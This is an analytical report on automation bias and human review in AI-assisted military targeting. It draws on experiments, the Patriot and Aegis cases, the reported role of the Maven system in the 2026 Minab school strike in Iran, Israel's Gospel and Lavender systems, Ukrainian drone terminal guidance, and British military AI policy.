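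The trainees did need help, because in one of the two scenes they were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper version of that scene imply that the trainees were right about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. By those estimates, they would have shot most of the people holding cameras, and correct labels did not prevent this.

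The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people are confident in what they see. A man with a rifle fits that description better than the building on the naval base does, because an officer can't tell from a roof whether missiles or patients are underneath.

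### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias was much stronger in an experiment with radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

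| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. They were qualified and doing a familiar job, so trained targeting officers may make the same mistake.

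Other medical studies have found smaller effects. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites one in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6 percent of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites another in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. The problem also occurs with newer software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study that found significant automation bias in physicians who used a large language model for diagnosis.

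Three differences between the experiments may explain why the radiologists followed wrong advice so much more often than the cadets. The radiologists had just seen ten right suggestions in a row, whereas the cadets' adviser was right only about half the time. Rating a mammogram also requires more interpretation than matching the shape of a wing to a guide. And the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell how much each of these mattered.

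Other evidence suggests that a good track record makes people less careful. The West Point paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending. More accurate targeting software could therefore make officers worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

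An officer reviewing buildings is in some ways more like the radiologists than the cadets. The software has probably been right many times before, the evidence needs interpretation, and the officer sees the recommendation from the start. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, but these would be much rarer at the 2 percent error rate assumed earlier, so an officer would have even less reason to expect one. Still, the Israeli personnel also worked with a realistic targeting system and were reluctant to trust it, so the comparison with radiologists is limited.

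### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two coalition aircraft they mistook for threats, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air defense system. The two have similar automation. Both can identify an approaching aircraft or missile and either alert a person to engage it or fire without human input while a person watches and can stop the attack.

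The Army and Navy used this automation differently. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said the crews' training emphasized "rote drills" over judgment. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews more reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop confirmed an attack on a target that the system had misidentified.

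The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified people worked to identify an aircraft, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might malfunction, and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that didn't respond. But if time was short and the contact still hadn't responded correctly, they had to assume it was an enemy.

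Human judgment can also fail when the machine is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that training and doctrine can make people rely on the same kind of automation too much or too little. That is plausible, but a few accidents are not enough to show which service had the safer approach. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures for the 2003 incidents, so training was only part of the problem.

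The case adds evidence from trained crews making real decisions in combat, which the experiments lack. The crews also had a much better reason to hurry than someone reviewing a fixed building as a target.

### What has helped people check?

Explanations are the best-supported remedy in the military experiments, but mainly for aversion to machine advice. More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human advice, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations led people to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. Explanations would help an officer who is about to ignore a correct warning, but could do harm if they make the officer more comfortable with a wrong recommendation.

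The content of the explanation probably matters a lot. The West Point paper cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the building on the naval base, "missile crates identified" would be a poor explanation. Adding the image and its date would at least let the officer notice that the image was three years old.

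The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see the greater reliance on the well-tested adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is generally sensible, but it helps only if the description is accurate. In this experiment, the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. People could likewise trust a targeting program too much in a city because it had passed its tests in the desert.

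These descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole. A confidence score for each recommendation could be more useful, because it might help an officer decide which of the 200 buildings to examine first. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists possible remedies that include showing uncertainty, training people on where the system is reliable, and emphasizing their accountability. But if a score were based on outdated records, its precision would not give the officer better evidence.

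Another promising idea is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and the researchers reminded them of their first answer before they made the final choice. This may be one reason why the cadets rarely followed wrong advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't measure how much deciding first helped. Deciding first also requires the officer to review the evidence unaided, which is much of the work that the software was supposed to save.

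The military experiments varied who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was and how much detail came with it, but not the number of reviewers, and they didn't force anyone to wait. They therefore can't show how many errors a second reviewer or a forced delay would catch. With 2,000 targets and 24 minutes of review for each, a complete second review would take another 800 staff hours. A forced delay would take less staff time if officers could work on other targets while they waited, but it wouldn't help an officer who had no new evidence.

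### How far do the results apply to approving strikes?

People followed the machine's wrong advice in anywhere from a few percent of cases to most of them, depending on the task and who was doing it, so the evidence doesn't support a single catch rate for all targets. The 50 percent catch rate assumed earlier for a six-minute review is within that range, but no experiment here tested the same officers on the same buildings with six minutes and then an hour. We can reasonably expect more errors with less time, but we can only guess how many more.

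The choice of participants also limits what we can conclude from the results. The public sample included few people who would ever approve a strike, and the cadets and Australian trainees were still at the start of their careers. Experienced officers might do better, as the most experienced radiologists did. But they may also have worked with a reliable program for years and stopped expecting it to fail. The Israeli sample is more relevant, but participants in an experiment don't have a commander waiting for the next target or a real enemy who might escape.

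Most of these experiments tested errors of commission. The West Point design couldn't measure omissions, as its authors acknowledge, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap when software chooses 200 buildings out of 5,000. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives the machine's choice too much weight, from cases in which some options never appear. An officer who carefully checks all 200 buildings could avoid every error of commission and still not know that the software had left out a better target with no civilians nearby.

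Officers sometimes fail to check a recommendation because of their command's procedures, not because of bias. If those procedures tell officers to accept any recommendation above a certain score, an officer who approves a clinic as a target may simply be following orders. Kahn and colleagues attribute such mistakes to senior leaders' decisions, which training individual officers to be more skeptical wouldn't fix.

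Officers also have to decide whether a correctly identified target is worth attacking. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require forces to attack all of them. He gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. The human process limits destruction because it finds so few targets, but with the AI system, someone has to decide to hold back. Experiments on individual recommendations can't show whether officers would.

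## What happened when AI-assisted targeting was used at scale against Iran?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to help plan its air campaign, Operation Epic Fury. A few hours into the war, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The campaign is important evidence of how officers check targets when they face a real deadline and a real enemy, which the experiments on machine advice couldn't recreate.

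### What the software did and what people did

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described Maven to Democracy Now! as a kind of Google Earth for war. Users see a map covered in white dots, each with details such as coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Centcom also used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude is a language model made by Anthropic, which is in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

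Senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information quickly, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports. Pentagon data show 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 342 a day. Most other details of how staff used the software come from journalists' interviews with unnamed officials.

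Press accounts use the figure 1,000 for different things. Kane and Chaudhry use it for targets that the software generated and ranked within a day. Bloomberg News reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Indian Express adds that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets "in a matter of days". If staff had found and approved all of them in a single day, they would have averaged one every 86 seconds. They more likely approved most of the opening targets before the war, since the missiles had to launch on the first morning.

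"Generating" a target may also suggest more than the software did. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defense official explains that specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. For a fixed site, Maven probably ranked an old database entry rather than discovering the building.

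Even so, Maven saved staff a lot of work. In past conflicts, they spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and working out how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that the campaign's opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Centcom therefore seems to have used at least part of the time saved to attack more targets, though it could also draw on other improvements since 2003.

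Claude's contribution is harder to isolate because press accounts of the Minab strike mostly discuss Maven's AI as a whole. It isn't publicly known whether Claude ever processed the entry for the school. Language models sometimes invent facts. Leading models did so on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions in HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark cited by Kane and Chaudhry, although newer models may do better. But the false information about Minab was already in a military database.

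### How a school became a target

The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg News story carried by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation, who said they could share only some of what they knew. Separate reports by CNN and the New York Times also rely largely on unnamed sources.

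The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Builders appear to have finished the separating walls by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school was also easy to find online, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes its website.

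In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. CNN's sources also said that a separate tool had picked up the changes. They may have meant the same note, since Straight Arrow News says the tool stored the analyst's remark. Later reviews left the main entry unchanged, and the Pentagon's investigators were examining why, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

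In late February 2026, negotiations with Iran collapsed and the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Analysts didn't have time to update every record. CNN reported that they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes sense for locating targets, because a launcher's position can be out of date within an hour while a building's doesn't change, but it doesn't account for changes in how people use the building.

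CNN reported that much of the intelligence on the opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. NDTV cites a New York Times report that officials used satellite images that were seven years old and didn't show the school. These reports are hard to reconcile, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the officials may have looked at only part of the compound. In any of these cases, they relied on old material about a site that commercial satellites had since photographed.

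Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it further. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout, The New Indian Express reports. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but Bloomberg's sources couldn't explain why. Nobody from the civilian harm mitigation staff reviewed the site.

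On the morning of Saturday, 28 February, a school day in Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters that includes the school, so the missiles that hit it were part of a larger attack on the compound.

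### What did planners think the building was?

Early reports disagreed about why the school was hit. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said that the United States had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but didn't know whether US forces had missed the depot or mistaken the school for it. A third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

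The same day, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. United Nations investigators later determined that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. If they are right, the missiles went where the planners aimed them, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

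The building's label, "Revolutionary Guard facility", would have been hard for reviewers to disprove from a photograph because it could describe almost any building in the old compound, including an office or a barracks. A label such as "factory" is easier to test, since an analyst can look for loading bays, deliveries and heavy power lines. A soccer pitch would not have ruled out a military facility, because soldiers play soccer too. But assembly rows and play markings beside a separate public entrance should have prompted questions from anyone who saw a recent image.

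### An unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school site. The Associated Press (2026) also quoted an unnamed official as saying that the military had evidence of the strike almost immediately. By early March, a preliminary review had found that the United States was likely responsible.

The military did not complete its usual process for learning from a strike. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, according to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of early July, nobody had ordered the next stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the available evidence. One source said that review couldn't run at the same time as an independent investigation, which the Pentagon had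 given to a general from outside Centcom. That would explain the missing review, but CNN's other sources said Centcom also gave only a few officers access to what investigators learned from interviews.

Other commanders could have used that information. If old records on fixed sites caused the strike, the same weakness probably affected other targets. About 12,000 more strikes followed in the next 37 days. The independent investigators gave Centcom their findings in April, when that phase of the campaign was over or nearly over. Centcom might have warned its targeting staff privately before then, but CNN's sources said access was unusually tight.

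In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the final report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, despite demands from Congress. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that officials had described the investigation as all but complete for several months. News searches from the start of November to early December found no sign of the report's release, so nobody outside the government can compare Bloomberg's account with the investigators' findings.

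Bloomberg's sources may have wanted to blame the software or the staff cuts rather than their own offices. Still, the New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg all reported that outdated intelligence led to the strike, and CNN and Bloomberg described a warning that never reached the main database. The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be. The satellite images are the strongest evidence because anyone can check them. They show that the school was visibly separate from the base, but they don't show what the officers saw.

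### The UN finding and the American response

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times reports that the mission examined the Minab strike and a strike the same day at Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. The mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school in Minab was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

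The report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. An honest mistake about a building isn't usually a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to examine what particular officers knew and what they chose not to check. Human Rights Watch (2026) also cites the duty to verify targets. Commercial companies were selling recent images of the school, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could feasibly have obtained one.

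The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians" and cited the continuing investigation. President Trump had suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawks, though no US official has offered evidence of this. In July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

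Cooper partly defended the strike to Congress in May by saying that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That may fairly describe the wider area, and Iran did put children at risk by running a school next to a base. Amnesty International, which called the strike unlawful, also said that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. But while an active base would be a lawful target, its presence would not make the school next door one. The attackers would still have had to check which buildings were on which side of the wall.

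### Who was supposed to notice the old data?

Bloomberg and CNN report different failures in handling the outdated record. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff wrongly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems did flag the record, but senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of those sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to CNN's report as carried by Egypt Independent. They also said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

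Both accounts could be true. Straight Arrow News identifies the databases as the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, a newer, AI-powered platform meant to replace it. The alerts may have appeared in those databases but not in Maven. Commanders could then have known that many records were old, while a targeting officer saw an entry with no alert and assumed that the software had checked it. Or the alerts may have appeared in Maven too, and staff may have assumed that someone senior had dealt with them.

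Who is responsible depends on which of these happened. If Maven dropped the warnings, whoever designed the link between the systems made a serious mistake. If commanders saw the warnings and overrode them, better software would have changed little. A log of what each user saw would probably settle the question, but the Pentagon hasn't published one.

The alerts may also have been less specific than headlines about ignored warnings suggest. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, which is not the same as a warning that a building had become a school. If much of the target data was ten years old, hundreds of records may have carried such an alert, and officers who see the same alert on many records soon stop treating it as information about any one building. Still,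 the alerts would have given commanders a list of records to check or leave out.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

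Palantir didn't create the false record, so its reply is reasonable on that point, but it leaves open whether the software's design led people to trust the record. Users could easily believe that a program combining so many sources would detect a contradiction. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the underlying intelligence, which suggests that Maven didn't do this reliably before. The company also had staff at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, so officers who were unsure what it checked could presumably have asked them.

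### The missing civilian harm review

After a series of strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Michigan Public (2026) explains that the resulting teams help commanders plan strikes and check that targets are military. They also contribute to no-strike lists, point out areas with many civilians, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons.

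About 200 people once worked on this mission, including roughly 30 at a central office, according to ProPublica's reporting in Straight Arrow News. Hegseth cut the staff by around 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few of the posts.

The team missed Minab only partly because of the cuts. The officials also told Bloomberg of a decision not to involve civilian harm staff in planning and operations. Their review had become routine in recent years but wasn't mandatory, so dropping it broke no rule. Cutting the posts didn't break any rule of the targeting process either.

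A rough calculation suggests how much each decision mattered. Suppose the staff had five days to review 1,000 targets and each specialist worked ten hours a day. A team of ten would have had 30 minutes for each target, and a single specialist only three. If one target in ten was near civilians, the single specialist could have spent 30 minutes on each of those by reviewing only those. One person might then have managed the work if planners had involved her, but she would have needed a current map to know which hundred to examine, because the old database did not show the school at Minab.

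Officials cited by Bloomberg thought it unclear whether a civilian harm review would have raised doubts about the site, but it seems to have been the most promising check. The other reviewers were mostly confirming that a known military site was worth attacking, while a civilian harm specialist would have asked who lived, worked or studied there. She might then have found the school's website or a recent satellite image, although a rushed specialist could also have accepted the site's military label.

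### Which failures needed AI?

The reported failures began long before the war, and most of them could have happened without AI.

| Reported failure | Did it need AI? | Did it need haste? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody updated the main database after the school was separated from the base | No | No |
| The analyst's 2019 note stayed in an unconnected system | No | No |
| Analysts left fixed sites largely unverified before the war | No | Probably |
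| Commanders approved targets despite alerts about old data | No | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | It needed software that people trusted | No, but haste made checking by hand harder |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | No | No, because of the cuts and the decision to leave the team out |
| Forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in a day | Not strictly, but AI made it much easier | Yes |

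The original error would have existed without Maven or a hurried war. Planners hit the wrong building long before Maven, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program could have processed far more information than the people who missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. Even a scan of Iranian business listings would have found the school.

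That is a good argument for building a program to do those searches. It is a weaker defense of how Centcom used AI, because the command already had an AI system that drew on many sources and still approved the school as a target. The software's ability to catch such an error made no difference if nobody had set it up to do so. Staff who thought it was already running those searches had less reason to do their own.

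Without Maven, planners facing the same deadline might have attacked fewer targets or skipped even more checks. Even an opening attack half as large could have included the school, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. AI may therefore have made little difference to this strike. It is more likely to have increased the number of unverified buildings in the attack as a whole, since the target list grew faster than analysts could update the records it relied on.

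Haste seems a more direct cause. With another week, analysts might have reached the fixed sites, and commanders would have had less reason to bypass the alerts. The best defense of the timetable is that surprise can save lives. Striking many sites at once had a military purpose, because Iran could have fired or moved its missiles if it had known an attack was coming.

The need for surprise determined when the first missile landed, but it didn't require commanders to hit every building on the list in the first wave. They could have struck the confirmed missile sites on 28 February and waited to strike buildings with decade-old records until someone had checked them. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors, and that rushing to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack without time to plan. The United States chose when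 to start this war, so its leaders had more control over the timetable than a crew chasing a launcher.

More time might not have been enough, though. The analyst's note sat in the wrong system from 2019 until the war, and no one connected it to the main database. A planner with another month would have found the same wrong answer if they had consulted only that database.

### What did human approval add?

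Several people reviewed the school before the missiles launched, and a human approved the strike, consistent with Cooper's assurance. An effective review also needs enough time, independent evidence, the authority to refuse and someone who can be held responsible.

Nobody has published how long the reviewers spent on the school in Minab. They had to get through more than 1,000 targets in a few days, but some targets may have received hours of attention. The school may have looked too simple to need much time, since it was a fixed site with a long-standing entry in the official database. That would have been a poor reason to hurry, because the entry was out of date.

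The lack of independent evidence was probably the decisive weakness. A lawyer told that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard may advise, correctly given that information, that it is a military objective. If every reviewer started from that label, high confidence at every stage meant only that nobody had contradicted the database. The 2019 note, the newer satellite images and the school's website could each have contradicted it, but apparently none reached the people who approved the strike.

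Commanders had the authority to remove the school from the list. If CNN's sources are right, some used their authority to go ahead despite the alerts. It is less clear whether a junior officer who asked for another day to check a single building would have been given one. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and the public accounts describe pressure to produce targets but no comparable pressure to remove doubtful ones.

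Responsibility is even harder to establish. The commander can say he relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, and the agency can say its analysts had to update more urgent records first. Staff who trusted Maven can blame the software, and Palantir can cite its contract. Some of these explanations may be fair, but together they make it hard to identify anyone who understood both how old the record was and how much everyone else relied on it. As of early December, the Pentagon had not publicly named anyone responsible for the mistake.

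Human approval made the strike an authorized act of the US military, so investigators have commanders to question. It may also have stopped other bad strikes, but nobody has published how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected. If the school was the only wrong target among the first 1,000, the error rate was 0.1 percent, far below the 2 percent of wrong proposals in the earlier model, but the true rate is unknown. In the school's case, the public evidence suggests that the approvals authorized a strike based on the database entry but added no new information about the building.

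## What have other militaries written, and what have they done?

Other militaries also promise that people will review targets, and outsiders struggle to check those promises too. Israel has used targeting software in Gaza since at least 2021, Ukraine builds drones that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact, and Britain is connecting its sensors to its weapons through a faster network. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in individual attacks.

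### Israel: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army's Gospel software (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The army has acknowledged using it and praised its speed. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the software produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, and that the army attacked half of them.

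Lavender, software used by the Israeli army, rates people instead of buildings. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published testimony about it from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent were correct, and then allowed staff to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

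If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Fifty officers spending an hour on each name would have needed a little over four months. That is a lot of work, but a large intelligence service could have done it, so the short checks were a choice about how fast to attack.

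Confirming that the target was a man would also have caught few of the errors the officers described, because many of the people misidentified would have been men. The officers said the software sometimes confused fighters with police officers, relatives, people who had the same name, or someone who had taken over a fighter's old phone.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own orders.

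The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines intelligence into a score can influence an analyst as much as a program called a target generator. The more important disagreement is about what officers do. A directive can require an independent examination while officers spend 20 seconds on one, and the army hasn't published records showing how long they took. Still, the six officers who spoke to +972 can't speak for the whole army, and readers can't check who they were or what they saw. Israeli personnel were also reluctant to trust targeting software in experiments, which gives some reason to doubt the officers' account, but the officers said they were under constant pressure to supply targets.

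Later reporting supports parts of the account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued at the start of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had acted lawfully throughout. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that a spreadsheet had been attached to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. Its Arabic title meant "finals", and it listed at least 1,000 students taking exams. An intelligence officer caught the error because he opened the file and understood Arabic, and a 20-second check that the students were male would have missed it.

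In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of Palestinian fighters. It listed about 8,900 as dead or probably dead by May of that year, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army disputed the figures. Even if correct, they don't show how much Lavender contributed to the deaths, because the database omits fighters whom Israel never identified, and the death toll also depended on the choice of bombs, the timing of strikes and the number of civilians a commander was willing to risk.

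Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, states that by November 2026 Israel and the United States had used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The scale of use is therefore better established than it was in 2024, but the evidence for the 37,000 names, the 10 percent error rate and the 20-second checks is still mostly the officers' own accounts.

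### Ukraine: the last few hundred meters

A pilot steers most small Ukrainian attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Russian jamming often cuts the video link near the front, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Terminal guidance is meant to let the drone reach its target anyway. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks the software onto it. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone toward it, even if the pilot loses the video.

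A person chooses the target seconds or minutes before impact. After the drone locks on, the pilot can usually still break off the attack until the link fails. If the link fails 500 meters from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes another 18 seconds to arrive. In that time, a soldier could climb out of the targeted vehicle with his hands up, or the tracker could switch from an army truck to the bus beside it, and the pilot couldn't intervene. Artillery crews accept a similar period without control each time they fire, though a shell won't switch to a different vehicle on the way.

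The military advantage seems large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from nearly seven. Such figures usually come from developers and military users, who want the technology to spread. They measure how often drones reach the target the pilot picked, not whether it was the right target.

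Under US rules, a drone like this would be semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. Ukraine doesn't appear to have published a rule comparable to Directive 3000.09, so there is little written policy to compare with its practice. Its officials have generally said that a person should decide whether to use lethal force. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, describes operators who increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of piloting each one. It also reports that manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while a person still decides whether to strike.

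That expectation is a forecast by companies, and nothing public would stop them from changing their minds. Ukrainian pilots have kept choosing targets for practical reasons too. They can tell a decoy or a friendly vehicle from a real target better than a cheap chip can, and wasting a drone leaves one fewer for the next attack. These reasons will weaken as recognition software improves, and they are already weaker where jamming is so heavy that the pilot never gets a clear look. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists say drones able to strike targets independently have been deployed in some conflict zones, though not widely.

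### Britain: a policy for all military AI and a faster network

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon starts. An officer who tells a drone where to search, for how long and for what kind of vehicle might therefore satisfy the policy without approving any strike.

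The ministry's more detailed directive, JSP 936, followed in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software that only advises people, such as a program that ranks buildings. Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves such software out. JSP 936 also requires named senior officers to take responsibility for how their organizations use AI, and teams have to assess ethical risks and keep evidence that their systems are dependable. But neither British document sets a minimum time for reviewing a target.

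The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 then called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, and ministers promised more than £1 billion for it and related work. The network would let any suitable sensor pass a target to any suitable weapon. In the government's example, a ship or satellite finds a target and an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation disables it. The British Army tested Project Asgard, its contribution to the network, in Estonia in May 2025.

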